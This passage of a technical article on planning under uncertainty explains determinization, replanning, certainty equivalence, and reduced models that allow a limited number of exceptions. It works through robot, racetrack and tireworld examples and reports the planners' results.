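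Some of the 2018 domains show what this made possible. In Push Your Luck, a player rolls dice and may stop at any time to collect the product of the numbers rolled, but loses them all if a number comes up twice. A planner that assumes the next number will be new has no reason to stop until every number has come up. In another domain, the planner protects an endangered fish. Enough rain connects the fish's springs to those of an invasive species, and extinction carries a very large penalty. In a third, a satellite photographs the Earth. There are only four actions, but the clouds can change everywhere at once, so the number of possible next states is immense and turning each outcome into a separate action would be infeasible.

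Winning planners continued to use determinization, but in a different role. Röger and Keller explain that Prost, the winner in 2011 and 2014, uses it only to first estimate how good an action is. Prost then searches the probabilistic model, which can correct the estimate. The 2018 winner, Prost-DD, also used a determinized model for its estimates. One version dropped outcomes with a probability below 0.5, and another those below 0.1. An outcome left out of the estimate can still influence the final choice, because the search may encounter it.

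Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2024) report in *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* that full replanning was effective even in the 2023 competition, which introduced continuous quantities such as position and speed.

### How much does an ignored outcome cost?

Competition scores combine several effects, including the planner's speed and the choice of problems. The loss in performance from ignoring an outcome can be calculated separately, because a replanning agent follows a policy in the full model. It chooses its actions using a simplified model, but it still takes one action in each state it reaches, and the real probabilities determine what happens next.

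Write V*(s) for the least expected cost from state s in the full model, and Q*(s, a) for the expected cost of taking action a in s and acting optimally from then on. The difference Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is the cost of making that one choice badly. It is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. If V^π(s₀) is the expected cost of the replanning agent from the start state s₀, then

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) - V^*(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \big(Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)\big)\Big],$$

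where the sum runs over the states the agent visits and the actions it chooses there. The agent's total excess cost is the expected sum of the costs of its individual bad choices.

To see why, replace Q*(s, a) by its definition, the cost of the action plus the expected value of V* in the next state. On average, each term in the sum is then

$$C(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

When these terms are added up, V* cancels for every state between the start and the goal, since it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is the agent's total cost minus V*(s₀), because the goal has value zero. This calculation requires the agent to reach a goal with finite expected cost. If a dead end carries a finite penalty D, the same calculation works with the dead end as a final state of value D. Reinforcement learning researchers call this result the performance difference lemma.

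The sidewalk robot shows what replanning can recover. High speed costs 1 and has a 0.1 chance of causing a slide, while low speed costs 2 and has a 0.02 chance. Suppose the best route from the street to the goal costs 50, and continuing with the old instructions after a slide costs 150.

| Robot | Speed | Cost from the street | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the slide in advance | Low | 50 | 3 |
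| Ignores the slide, then replans | High | 50 | 6 |
| Ignores the slide, never replans | High | 150 | 16 |

The robot that never replans has an excess cost of 13. Of this, 3 comes from choosing high speed and 10 from the one-in-ten chance of wasting 100 in the street. Replanning saves the 10 but not the 3, because the robot replans only after it has taken the risk.

FF-Replan would keep taking it because its planning model still contains no slides. If the route has ten such stretches, and getting out of the street brings the robot to the start of the next stretch, the excess cost grows to 30.

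If the street is a dead end with a penalty of 1,000, high speed has an expected cost of 101 and low speed 22. The excess cost is now 79, and replanning recovers none of it because nothing the robot does in the street can reduce the penalty.

At the other extreme, ignoring an outcome may do no harm. High speed is still the best choice if the cost of getting from the street to the goal is below 12.5. If that cost is 15, low speed is better, but its total cost is only 0.2 lower. Replanning works well in problems like these, where accounting for the ignored outcome either doesn't change the best action or changes it to one that is only slightly better.

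Looking for a parking space is a practical example. The planner in *Efficient Parking Search using Shared Fleet Data* (2024) picks a route assuming the most likely future will occur, and replans if another car takes the space. Driving to the next intersection takes little time, so the driver can usually change course early and loses little. The paper calls the problem "probabilistically uninteresting" in most settings.

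### Repairing the choice before the surprise

An agent could also check how its replanning is likely to turn out before it acts. Yoon and colleagues tried this with *policy rollout*. For each action available in the current state, the planner simulates that action in the full model and lets FF-Replan choose all the later ones. It repeats the simulation several times, averages the lengths of the resulting plans and takes the action with the shortest average.

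For the sidewalk robot with a cost of 50 from the street, the average simulated cost would be 6 at high speed and 3 at low speed, so the robot would slow down. Each simulated future still relies on FF-Replan, but some include the slide, and the cost of those futures counts against the action that made the slide likely. In a trial on the 2006 version of Exploding Blocksworld, the prototype did significantly better than FF-Replan alone.

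The method needs enough simulations to encounter the bad outcome. With ten runs per action, there is a 35% chance that none of the high-speed runs includes a slide, and high speed then looks better. Detecting rare disasters requires many more runs, and each run may call the classical planner several times.

### When planning on the average loses nothing

In one important class of problems, an agent can ignore randomness when it plans and still act optimally. Suppose that a robot is x centimeters from the center of its path and makes a steering correction u. Its next position is

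$$x_{t+1} = f x_t + g u_t + w_t,$$

where f and g are fixed numbers and w is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The robot's steering does not affect the noise. Each step costs qx² + ru², so the robot pays for being off center and for steering hard.

Assume that the least expected cost from the next position has the form px² + c, with p and c constant. The expected cost of a correction u is then

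$$q x^2 + r u^2 + p\,(f x + g u)^2 + p\sigma^2 + c.$$

The noise contributes only the term pσ², which is the same for every u. The best correction is therefore the one the robot would choose if there were no noise at all:

$$u = -\frac{f g p}{r + g^2 p}\,x.$$

Substituting this into the cost gives another expression of the form px² + c, with new constants, so the same argument works for every earlier step. Control engineers call this property *certainty equivalence*.

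For example, if the robot is 10 centimeters off center with one correction to make, and f, g, r and p are all 1, a correction of −5 costs 25 for steering and 25 for the remaining distance, or 50 in total. This leaves out the cost of its present position, which it can no longer change. A correction of −4 costs 52. Noise with a variance of 4 adds 4 to both totals, so −5 is still better by 2.

The robot has to keep observing its position and recalculating. If it worked out all its corrections at the start, it would not correct for noise that pushed it aside later. If it replans at every step, its excess cost is zero in every state, so in this case replanning makes up for everything the plan ignored.

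The result depends on the noise being independent of the action. Suppose instead that hard steering makes the wheels slip, so that the variance of the noise is u². A correction of −5 then has an expected cost of 75, while the best correction, about −3.3, has an expected cost of about 67. A planner that replaces the noise with its average still chooses −5. The same problem arises for the sidewalk robot, because its speed changes the probability of a slide.

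The quadratic cost is also essential. Suppose a gust pushes the robot half a meter to the left or right with equal probability. The average push is zero, so a planner that uses the average may send the robot along the edge of the sidewalk, where half the gusts would push it into the road. This can happen because the cost of leaving the sidewalk rises abruptly at the curb, whereas a quadratic cost rises smoothly on both sides of the path.

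GurobiPlan, one of the two planners that Gimelfarb and colleagues tested in 2024, replaces every random quantity with its mean, so an event with a probability of 0.1 becomes a fixed value of 0.1. This gives the right expected cost when the cost is proportional to the quantity, as with a fixed charge for each slide. In other problems it is an approximation, and the planner relies on replanning to limit the effect of the error.

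### Loops

Replanning can also go on forever. Röger and Keller warn that an agent can get stuck if it repeatedly makes a plan, takes one action, observes the new state and plans again. Suppose a fast classical planner finds a plan from state A that begins by going to B, and a plan from B that begins by going to A. Both plans would reach the goal, but an agent that discards its plan after each step moves back and forth without finishing either.

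FF-Replan avoids this trap by storing its plans. Every state in its table has an action that begins some chain of possible outcomes leading to the goal. If the problem has finitely many states and no dead ends, and the planner always finds a plan, the agent will eventually follow one of these chains to the goal by chance.

Replanning can take a very long time to succeed. Suppose a shortcut costs 1 and works once in a thousand attempts, leaving the agent where it was when it fails. A reliable route costs 2. All-outcomes determinization chooses the shortcut every time, at an expected cost of 1,000. Trying the shortcut once and then taking the reliable route if it fails would cost 2.998 on average, so each bad choice adds just under 1 to the optimal cost of 2. The total excess is 998 because the agent makes that choice a thousand times on average.

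If the model's probabilities are wrong, repeating an action may never work. An agent whose model gives a jammed door a 0.9 chance of opening will keep pushing it. The agent could detect the error by counting its failures, since five in a row would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance if the model were right. FF-Replan doesn't count failures. When a push leaves the state unchanged, it finds that state in its table and repeats the action stored there.

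In *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees*, Schmalz notes that current replanners cannot guarantee that they will find an optimal solution or reach the goal. Schmalz proposes a planner called CoGNeRe, which uses methods from operations research to provide guarantees.

### Surprises that the agent does not notice

An agent can replan after an unexpected outcome only if it notices that outcome. In the competitions this was never a problem, because the server sent the complete state after every action. A robot has to work out its state from its sensors, so it may not notice that something has gone wrong and may continue with its old plan.

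In the sidewalk example, replanning reduced the expected cost by 10 because it kept the robot from incurring a cost of 100 in the street. If the robot notices only half of its slides, replanning reduces the expected cost by only 5, so the total rises from 6 to 11. Sensors that detected every slide would recover the other 5, but the robot would still have chosen the wrong speed.

### Time spent replanning

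The competition server also waited while a planner computed, so planning time counted only against the overall time limit. That limit still affected the results. Yoon and colleagues attribute FF-Replan's two complete failures in the 2004 Blocksworld problems mainly to FF taking too long to find plans, rather than to bad luck or dead ends. They give the same explanation for its second places in Blocksworld and Elevators in 2006. In Blocksworld, the all-outcomes version averaged 75 seconds per successful attempt, compared with 2 seconds for FOALP. FF-Replan plans from scratch after every unexpected outcome, and Yoon and colleagues suggest reusing parts of the previous plan instead.

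Outside a simulation, the world keeps changing while a robot replans. A robot that stops in the road to replan may be hit by a car before it has a plan. The tutorial *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, lists processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends as drawbacks of replanning for a planetary rover.

Even a small delay can change which action is best. If getting to the goal from the street costs 10, high speed has an expected cost of 2 and low speed 2.2, so high speed is better. If working out what to do in the street adds the equivalent of 5, the expected costs become 2.5 and 2.3, and low speed is better. A planner that ignores the slide cannot account for this delay, because its model has no situation where it would need to replan. RFF, which won the competition in 2008, does some of that planning before the agent sets off.

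## What changes if a plan allows for a limited number of exceptions?

A plan can prepare for a few exceptions, whereas FF-Replan prepares for none and a planner that solves the full model prepares for every combination of them. *Fault Tolerant Planning* (Jensen, Veloso and Bryant, 2004) compares preparing for a few exceptions to boarding a twin-engine aircraft, which can recover if one engine fails but perhaps not if both do.

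One argument for allowing exceptions is that uncertainty in real problems often comes from rare failures of actions that otherwise have one certain result, and that almost any action can fail. There is therefore often no plan that succeeds whatever goes wrong. A plan that copes with up to n failures may well exist, and if failures are rare it will probably work.

Limiting the number of failures also saves computation. *Fault-Tolerant Planning under Uncertainty* (Pineda, Lu and colleagues, 2013) reports that allowing for errors slows down LAO\*, a heuristic search algorithm for SSPs, because the number of reachable states grows dramatically. *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2014) uses the idea of a limit to define a family of reduced models with two parameters, k and l.

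### Counting exceptions

The model divides the outcomes of each action into *primary outcomes*, which can occur any number of times, and *exceptions*, which can occur at most k times on any path from the start. No action may have more than l primary outcomes.

To enforce the limit, the model adds a counter j to each state s. The counter starts at k and drops by one whenever an exception occurs. (The 2014 paper counts up from zero instead, which makes no difference.) Suppose that outcome i of an action has probability pᵢ and leads to state sᵢ. While j is above zero, every outcome keeps its real probability:

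$$(s,j) \to \begin{cases} (s_i,\,j) & \text{with probability } p_i, \text{ if outcome } i \text{ is primary} \\ (s_i,\,j-1) & \text{with probability } p_i, \text{ if it is an exception} \end{cases}$$

Once j is zero, it stays there. The model then drops the exceptions and renormalizes the probabilities of the primary outcomes.

Suppose staying on the sidewalk is the robot's primary outcome, sliding is the exception, and one exception is allowed (k = 1). At high speed, the robot stays on the sidewalk with probability 0.9 and its counter remains at 1. With probability 0.1 it slides and the counter drops to 0. For the rest of that path, sliding has probability zero in the model at either speed.

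If l = 1 and k = 0, the counter starts at zero and every action has one certain result, so the model is a determinization. If each action's primary outcome is also its most likely one, the model is the determinization that FF-Replan used in the 2004 competition. All-outcomes determinization doesn't belong to the family, because it makes each outcome a separate action.

A primary outcome doesn't have to be likely or desirable. In one of Pineda and Zilberstein's 2014 examples, a car gets a flat tire with probability 0.4 on each move, and the flat is treated as the primary outcome, while arriving without one is the exception. When only one exception is allowed (k = 1), the exception counter is a yes-or-no variable. Their compiler adds this variable to a PPDDL problem so that an ordinary probabilistic planner can solve the reduced model.

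The diagram shows the paths that remain over three steps if each state has one action with a primary outcome (p) and an exception (x).

```
k = 0    start ─── p ─── p ─── p

k = 1    start ─┬─ p ─┬─ p ─┬─ p
                │     │     └─ x
                │     └─ x ─── p
                └─ x ─── p ─── p
```

If every path leads to different states, the full tree contains 15 states, of which the model with k = 0 keeps 4 and the model with k = 1 keeps 10. The difference grows with the length of the plan. At the tenth step the full tree adds 1,024 states, of which the reduced models keep 1, 11, 56 and 176 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

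The complete reduced model is larger than the full model because it has k + 1 copies of every state. It saves time only if the planner can reach few of those copies. In problems where many paths lead back to the same states, a large k can therefore add more planning time than it saves.

### Planning the next plan while acting

More than k exceptions may occur during execution, so the agent still has to replan. When its counter reaches zero, it has an action for its current state, but another exception could leave it in a state without one. Pineda and Zilberstein compute the next plan while the agent carries out that action, an approach called *continual planning*.

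The planner doesn't yet know where the current action will lead, so it creates an artificial start state with a single free action. The outcomes of this free action are all the possible results of the action under way, including exceptions, with their real probabilities. Each result starts with a fresh allowance of k exceptions. If the new plan is ready when the current action ends, the agent continues without a pause. The sidewalk robot would then have an instruction for getting out of the street as soon as it slid, and would work out the rest of its route on the way.

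This arrangement has a fixed rule for when to replan, so its expected cost can be calculated exactly. Let π(s, j) be the best action in the reduced model. While the counter is positive, the agent takes that action and the counter changes as described above. When the counter is zero, the agent takes π(s, 0), the full model's probabilities determine the next state, and the counter returns to k. The next pair of state and counter depends only on the current pair, which makes the process a *Markov chain*. Its expected cost W satisfies

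$$W(s,j) = C\big(s,\pi(s,j)\big) + \sum_{s',\,j'} \Pr(s',j' \mid s,j)\; W(s',j'),$$

with W equal to zero in goal states. Unlike the Bellman equation, this one has no minimum, because the actions are already fixed. Solving it for the start state gives the cost of using the reduced model in the real problem, and subtracting V\*(s₀) gives the excess cost. The calculation needs an action for every state and every value of the counter. For k above zero, finding those actions takes longer than solving the full problem, so the method is a way to study reduced models on problems of moderate size rather than something an agent would do as it acts.

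A small extension of the sidewalk example shows how the chain works. Suppose one stretch of sidewalk separates the robot from the goal, and the robot can reach the goal from the street in two ways. It can hop over the curb at a cost of 10, with a 0.1 chance of breaking a wheel and adding a further cost of 1,000, or it can use a ramp, which always has a cost of 50. Hopping has an expected cost of 110, so the best policy is to drive slowly and use the ramp if the robot slides into the street, for an expected cost of 3.

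With k = 1, the slide uses up the only exception, so the plan treats the hop as safe and gives the street a cost of 10. High speed then appears to cost 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 and low speed 2.2, so the robot drives fast and hops over the curb if it slides. The true expected cost, calculated from the chain, is 1 + 0.1 × 110 = 12. Determinization leads to the same actions and the same cost, so preparing for one exception brings no improvement here. With k = 2, the planner accounts for both risks and finds the best policy.

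### The racetrack

Pineda and Zilberstein tested their models on a benchmark in which a car drives around a track laid out on a grid. The state is the car's position and its velocity in two directions. On each move the driver can change each velocity by at most one unit, which gives nine actions. The car slips with probability 0.1, which leaves its velocity unchanged, and the acceleration goes wrong in one direction with probability 0.05. The aim is to finish in as few moves as possible.

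The track had 34,897 states. The best policies for the three goals tested needed 16.03, 14.96 and 20.00 moves on average. In the models with l = 1, the primary outcome was the most likely one. The models with l = 2 added slipping as a second primary outcome, but only for actions that accelerate in a single direction.

The table shows how far the expected cost of each model exceeded the optimum. It also shows the total planning time, including replanning, as a percentage of the time LAO\* took to solve the full model.

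| l | k | Extra cost, goal 1 | Extra cost, goal 2 | Extra cost, goal 3 | Time, goal 1 | Time, goal 2 | Time, goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19.5% | 34.6% | 19.2% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.4% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 7% | 16% | 25% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 48% | 59% | 119% |
| 2 | 0 | 14.5% | 28.9% | 20.5% | 0.07% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
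| 2 | 1 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 7% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 26% | 14% | 78% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 96% | 53% | 272% |

Most of the reduction in cost came from the first exception. With one primary outcome per action, allowing for one exception reduced the cost from at least 19% above the optimum to less than 4% above it, while planning still took under 2% of the time needed for the full model. Allowing for three exceptions brought the cost within 1% of the optimum, but planning took much longer. For the third goal, it took longer than solving the full model, which would have given the best policy. With k = 3, the reduced model has four copies of each state, or about 140,000 states, and the planner may have to solve it more than once.

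The counter returns to k with every new plan, so the limit applies to each plan and not to the whole journey. This helps explain why k = 1 did so well even though a typical run probably contained more than one exception. If each of 16 moves had a 15% chance of an exception, 72% of runs would have more than one and 21% would have more than three. Pineda and colleagues had already found in 2013 that continual planning can come close to the best performance even when the number of faults exceeds the limit.

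The second primary outcome was less useful. With k = 0, it reduced the expected number of moves for the first two goals but raised it from 23.83 to 24.09 for the third. A likely reason is that the planner's model now included the risk of slipping when the car accelerated in one direction but not when it accelerated in both, so accelerating in both looked safer than it was. A more complete model can therefore lead to a worse plan if it makes the comparison between actions less fair.

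Using two primary outcomes (l = 2) can be worthwhile if they are chosen better. On three other tracks, Pineda and Zilberstein compared the best possible determinization with the best possible model that had two primary outcomes and no exceptions. The determinization's cost was 9% to 49% above the optimum, while the two-outcome model's was 5% to 12% above it.

#### When planning time counts

The table above doesn't count planning time as part of the journey. An earlier test in the 2014 paper did, on a similar track with 34,991 states. Each action took one second, and each second of delay for planning counted as much as one move. With k = 0, the car had no action ready when an exception occurred and had to stop while it replanned, but with k = 1 it could plan while driving.

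For the first goal, the full model took almost five seconds to solve, which brought its total cost to 19.28. Determinization took 5 milliseconds but led to worse driving, and its total cost was 18.82. Allowing for one exception (k = 1), with one primary outcome per action, took 19 milliseconds and had a total cost of 14.58. For all three goals, the total costs of the k = 1 models were within 4% of a lower bound that ignores planning time, while those of determinization were at least 30% above it.

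Pineda and Zilberstein later gave the planner a fixed amount of time before each action, from 0.05 to 6.4 seconds, and had it choose the best action found in that time. With 200 milliseconds or less, the model with l = 1 and k = 1 performed best. The full model needed at least 3.2 seconds per action to do about as well. Extra time did not help when k = 0, because the planner had already found the best plan the simplified problem allowed.

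The right value of k thus depends on how much time the agent has, which may be hard to know in advance. *Efficient Probabilistic Reasoning Using Partial State-Space Exploration* (Pineda, 2019) describes a planner that starts with k = 0 and raises it each time it finishes solving the current model. On the racetrack, the planner did no better than the best fixed values, but it made good use of extra time and the user didn't have to choose k.

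### Leaving the certain part to a classical planner

On large problems, even a determinized model can take too long to solve optimally. But if each action has only one primary outcome, the part of the model where the counter is zero is deterministic, so a fast classical planner can handle it. FF-LAO\*, which Pineda and Zilberstein introduced in 2017, uses LAO\* to search the part where exceptions can still occur and the classical planner FF where the counter is zero.

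When FF finds a plan from such a state, LAO\* uses the plan's cost as the state's value and searches no further there. If FF finds none, LAO\* gives the state an infinite cost and avoids it if possible. FF doesn't always find the cheapest plan, so the combined policy may not be optimal even for the reduced model. But Pineda and Zilberstein prove that FF-LAO\* will find a policy that is certain to reach the goal in the reduced model, if one exists and the initial cost estimates are never too high.

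FF-LAO\* also replans earlier than the continual planner. If the agent reaches a state for which it has no action with a full counter, the planner makes a new plan that again allows for k exceptions. In the curb example with k = 1, the robot would replan in the street, account for the risk to its wheel and use the ramp. Its expected cost would fall from 12 to 6. It would still have driven too fast beforehand, and it would have to replan while standing in the road.

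The main test used four domains from the 2008 planning competition, with ten problems in each and 20 minutes to attempt each problem 50 times. It compared FF-LAO\* with RFF, the 2008 winner, and SSiPP, which considers every outcome but only a few steps ahead. Allowing for exceptions helped FF-LAO\* only in Exploding Blocksworld.

| Planner | Successful attempts out of 500 |
|---|---|
| FF-LAO\*, k = 3 | 252 |
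| SSiPP | 250 |
| FF-LAO\*, k = 1 | 214 |
| FF-Replan, all outcomes | 200 |
| FF-Replan, most likely outcomes | 187 |
| RFF | 187 |

With k = 0, FF-LAO\* had some success on only three of the ten problems. It had learned its primary outcomes from one small problem, and they evidently did not suit the larger ones well. Allowing exceptions more than compensated for this. The comparison with SSiPP is closer to a tie, since Pineda and Zilberstein tried values of k from 0 to 3 and reported the best one. In the other three domains the best value was k = 0, so any advantage there came from the choice of primary outcomes.

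### What the limit leaves out

A plan that allows for k exceptions ignores exception k + 1, however large k is. Raising k usually helps, but Pineda and Zilberstein point out that it can make a plan worse in contrived cases. Suppose the robot can choose between two routes. Route A costs 1 and has a 0.1 chance of a delay that costs 30, so its expected cost is 4. Route B costs 2 and has a 0.1 chance of a slide into the street, where the robot faces the same choice between the curb and the ramp as before.

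With k = 0, the robot estimates a cost of 1 for route A and 2 for route B, so it takes A, which happens to be the best choice. With k = 1, it correctly calculates a cost of 4 for A, but it calculates only 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 for B because it ignores the broken wheel. Under continual planning, it therefore takes B and hops over the curb after a slide, at a true expected cost of 13. With k = 2, it chooses A again.

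Planning for a limited number of exceptions also does not by itself guarantee success, even if no more than that number occur. Pineda and Zilberstein minimize expected cost, so their planner may accept a small chance that the first exception is fatal if avoiding it would raise the expected cost too much. Jensen and colleagues instead require plans to reach the goal in every case with at most n faults, which is possible only if the problem has enough redundancy, such as a second engine.

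Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, in *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, provide a similar guarantee for actions that leave the agent where it was when they fail. They assume that the agent cannot try a failed action again. To cope with K failures, the agent needs an action that leads, if it succeeds, to a state where the agent can still cope with K failures. If the action fails, the agent must be able to cope with K − 1 more failures without using that action. In their example, a traveler can reach the destination by car, by train or through another town, and so can cope with two failures. After more than K failures, the traveler can still look for another route, but there may not be one.

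These limits count exceptions without considering their severity or probability. A dropped screw and a slide into traffic each use up one exception, as do a one-in-three failure and a one-in-a-million failure. While the counter is positive, Pineda and Zilberstein's planner weighs each exception by its probability and cost, as the full model would. But two dropped screws reduce a counter of 2 to zero, and the planner then chooses the next action as if a slide were impossible.

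The error can be large even when the ignored exception is very unlikely. If a third exception has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring and would cost a million, it adds 1,000 to the expected cost, all of which a plan with k = 2 omits. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein make a related criticism of earlier reduced models, which assume that an agent can replan in any state. For example, a robot may be unable to replan safely after one surprise that leaves it in the road, even if it could do so after several on the sidewalk.

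## Which outcomes should a simplified model keep?

A planner that keeps only some outcomes of each action needs a way to choose them. It could keep the most likely outcome, the best one or the worst one, but each of these rules works in some domains and fails badly in others.

### Opposite choices in two domains

Triangle tireworld, where only some stops have spare tires, has just two single-outcome determinizations. One assumes that every move causes a flat, and the other that no move does. In 2014, Pineda and Zilberstein tried both on ten triangles of increasing size, with 100 trials each. They repeated the test in 2019 with 50 trials each and a limit of 20 minutes per problem. The table shows how many trials reached the goal.

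| Problem | Always a flat, 2014 (of 100) | Never a flat, 2014 (of 100) | Always a flat, 2019 (of 50) | Never a flat, 2019 (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 100 | 15 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 4 | 50 | 4 |
| 4 | 100 | 2 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 to 9 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 28 | 0 |

The pessimistic assumption works because it turns any stop without a spare into a dead end in the model. The planner therefore has to take the long route along the edge of the triangle, which is also the most reliable route in the full model. In problem 10, the planner reached the goal only 28 times in 2019 because it ran out of time.

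The 2019 paper gives 60% as the chance of a flat in one sentence and as the chance of no flat in another. The results show that the second is correct. In the smallest problem the direct route takes two moves, and a flat on arrival at the goal does no harm. A car whose plan ignores flats therefore succeeds whenever its first move causes no flat, which happened in 60 of 100 trials and 30 of 50. Each larger problem adds two moves, so the expected success rates for the next two are 0.6³, or 22%, and 0.6⁵, or 8%, roughly in line with the table. The code printed in the 2014 paper also sets the chance of a flat at 0.4.

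Keeping the most likely outcome would thus have led to the worse of the two plans. In the 2008 competition's version of the domain, a flat has a probability of 0.5, so the rule doesn't determine which outcome to keep. The most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan reached the goal in every attempt there, but Pineda and Zilberstein point out that this depended on how the program broke the tie.

Zenotravel needs the opposite assumption, that its "complete" steps succeed. A planner that assumes this reached the goal in every attempt at all ten problems, even though the steps succeed with probabilities between 1/25 and 1/2.

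The unwanted outcome has different consequences in the two domains. A failed step in Zenotravel requires one more attempt, while a flat without a spare ends the trip. The probabilities alone do not contain this information. A planner that always assumes the worst outcome fails in Zenotravel and, according to Pineda and Zilberstein, does poorly on the racetrack.

### One outcome or two?

Even the best choice of a single outcome can lead to a cost well above the optimum, as the comparison of three racetracks in the previous section showed. There, Pineda and Zilberstein grouped the car's actions by whether the driver accelerates in no direction, one direction or both, and kept the same outcomes for every action in a group. The table shows how far each model's cost exceeded the optimum on each track. It also includes all-outcomes determinization, with figures estimated from 1,000 simulations.

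| Track | States | Best single outcome | Best two outcomes | All-outcomes determinization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 239 | 9.2% | 5.4% | 126.8% |
| Medium | 2,219 | 28.2% | 7.4% | 118.6% |
| Large | 24,587 | 48.9% | 11.5% | 102.8% |

On the large track, any rule that keeps one outcome per group of actions would have produced a result at least 49% above the optimum. Keeping a second outcome removed about three quarters of that excess.

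All-outcomes determinization more than doubled the cost on every track, even though it keeps every outcome. When the driver doesn't accelerate, the car still has a small chance of speeding up or slowing down in each direction. The planner can choose which of these changes happens, so it may plan to reach the finish line without ever accelerating. Pineda and Zilberstein acknowledge that giving unlikely outcomes a higher cost would reduce the problem.

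### Learning which outcomes to keep

If no rule works everywhere, a program can test different choices on a small problem and use the best one on larger problems. Pineda and Zilberstein do this in two ways.

Their exhaustive method tries every determinization of a domain. It makes one choice for each type of action, so picking up block A and picking up block B keep the same outcome. Five types with two outcomes each give 2⁵, or 32, determinizations. For each one, the program simulates a replanning agent on the smallest problem. It selects the determinization with the highest success rate and uses average cost to break ties. In four domains from the 2008 competition, the whole process took about two minutes at most. These are the outcomes it kept, with their real probabilities:

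| Domain | Outcomes kept |
|---|---|
| Triangle tireworld | Every move causes a flat (0.5) |
| Zenotravel | Every "complete" step succeeds (0.04 to 0.5) |
| Exploding Blocksworld | A block detonates when put on the table (0.4) but not when put on another block (0.9) |
| Blocksworld | Picking up a block fails (0.25), putting a tower on a block fails (0.9), and the other three uncertain actions succeed (0.1 to 0.75) |

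In Exploding Blocksworld, the learned assumption makes the planner more likely to put blocks on other blocks, which protects the table. The odd mixture in ordinary Blocksworld may be partly due to chance. The choice matters little there, since every planner in the comparison solved all of those problems.

The exhaustive method becomes impractical as the number of action types grows. Ten types with three outcomes each have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, determinizations. The greedy method starts with the full model and repeatedly removes the outcome whose removal leads to the lowest true expected cost. Reducing 30 outcomes to 10 this way takes at most 410 evaluations (30 + 29 + … + 11).

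The program uses the Markov chain from the previous section to calculate each cost exactly. It rejects any removal that would create a dead end, which is a state with no route to the goal. To check for dead ends, it adds an artificial start state that leads to every other state, and links the goals back to it. If every state in this enlarged problem can reach every other, the model has no dead ends. Starting with an empty model and adding outcomes would not work, because the first few models would have no route to the goal.

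These calculations are slow, so the greedy method is practical only on small problems. Pineda and Zilberstein ran it on a track with 1,367 states to choose the primary outcomes for the much larger racetrack in the previous section. For the single-outcome model, the method selected the most likely outcomes, a choice that fails in triangle tireworld and Zenotravel.

Both methods assume that a small problem has the same structure as the larger ones. This is true in triangle tireworld, where assuming a flat tire is right for a triangle of any size. It was evidently not true in Exploding Blocksworld, where the learned determinization was poor and the planner had to allow for exceptions to compensate.

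### Outcomes that help only in combination

The value of keeping an outcome can depend on which others the model contains. Pineda and Zilberstein give an example with two actions, A and B, that each cost 1. Action A leads to a state with a remaining cost of 100 with probability 0.1, and to one with a remaining cost of 10 with probability 0.9. For action B, the remaining cost is 95 or 5 with equal probability. The true expected costs are

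$$A: 1 + 0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 10 = 20, \qquad B: 1 + 0.5 \times 95 + 0.5 \times 5 = 51,$$

so the agent should choose A. (The 2019 proof prints 19 for A, but the numbers in the example give 20.) The table shows what happens if the model leaves out some of the outcomes.

| Kept for A | Kept for B | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Choice | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 101 | 6 | B | 51 |
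| 100 | 95 and 5 | 101 | 51 | B | 51 |
| 100 and 10 | 5 | 20 | 6 | B | 51 |
| 100 and 10 | 95 and 5 | 20 | 51 | A | 20 |

If the model already contains both outcomes of B, adding A's good outcome saves 31. If it contains only B's good outcome, adding A's good outcome saves nothing, because B still appears to cost only 6.

This matters because greedy selection has a well-known guarantee for functions with diminishing returns, which mathematicians call *submodular*. Let f(M) be the value of keeping the set of outcomes M, here minus the true cost. The function is submodular if, for any outcome e not yet in the larger set N,

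$$f(M \cup \{e\}) - f(M) \;\ge\; f(N \cup \{e\}) - f(N) \quad \text{whenever } M \subseteq N.$$

Adding an outcome then helps a set at least as much as it helps any larger set that contains it. If the function also never decreases when an outcome is added, choosing the best outcome to add at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with the same number of additions. In the example, A's good outcome adds 0 to the smaller set and 31 to the larger one, so the guarantee does not apply.

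A program that adds one outcome at a time could easily get stuck here. Adding either one of the two missing outcomes to the model in the first row doesn't help, but adding both saves 31.

Greedy removal happens to find the best answer. It can drop A's bad outcome and B's good one without changing the choice, leaving a determinization in which the estimated costs are 11 for A and 96 for B. Both estimates are wrong, but the agent still chooses A, which has the optimal cost of 20. The other three determinizations lead it to choose B.

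### Choosing different outcomes in different states

All the models above keep the same outcomes of an action wherever the agent takes it. But a slide matters more beside a busy street than in an empty park. In 2017, Pineda and Zilberstein intended to make the choice of outcomes depend on features of the state. *Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy, 2018) describes a general way to do this. Its example is a robot that can cross an uncluttered area with a simple model but needs a more detailed one in a narrow corridor.

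Their method starts with several *outcome selection principles*, which are rules for deciding which outcomes to keep, such as "the most likely one" or "all of them". A *portfolio* Z is a set of at least two such principles. A *model selector* Φ assigns one of them to each combination of state and action, and the reduced model uses the resulting transitions:

$$T'(s,a,s') = T_{\Phi(s,a)}(s,a,s'), \qquad \Phi(s,a) \in Z.$$

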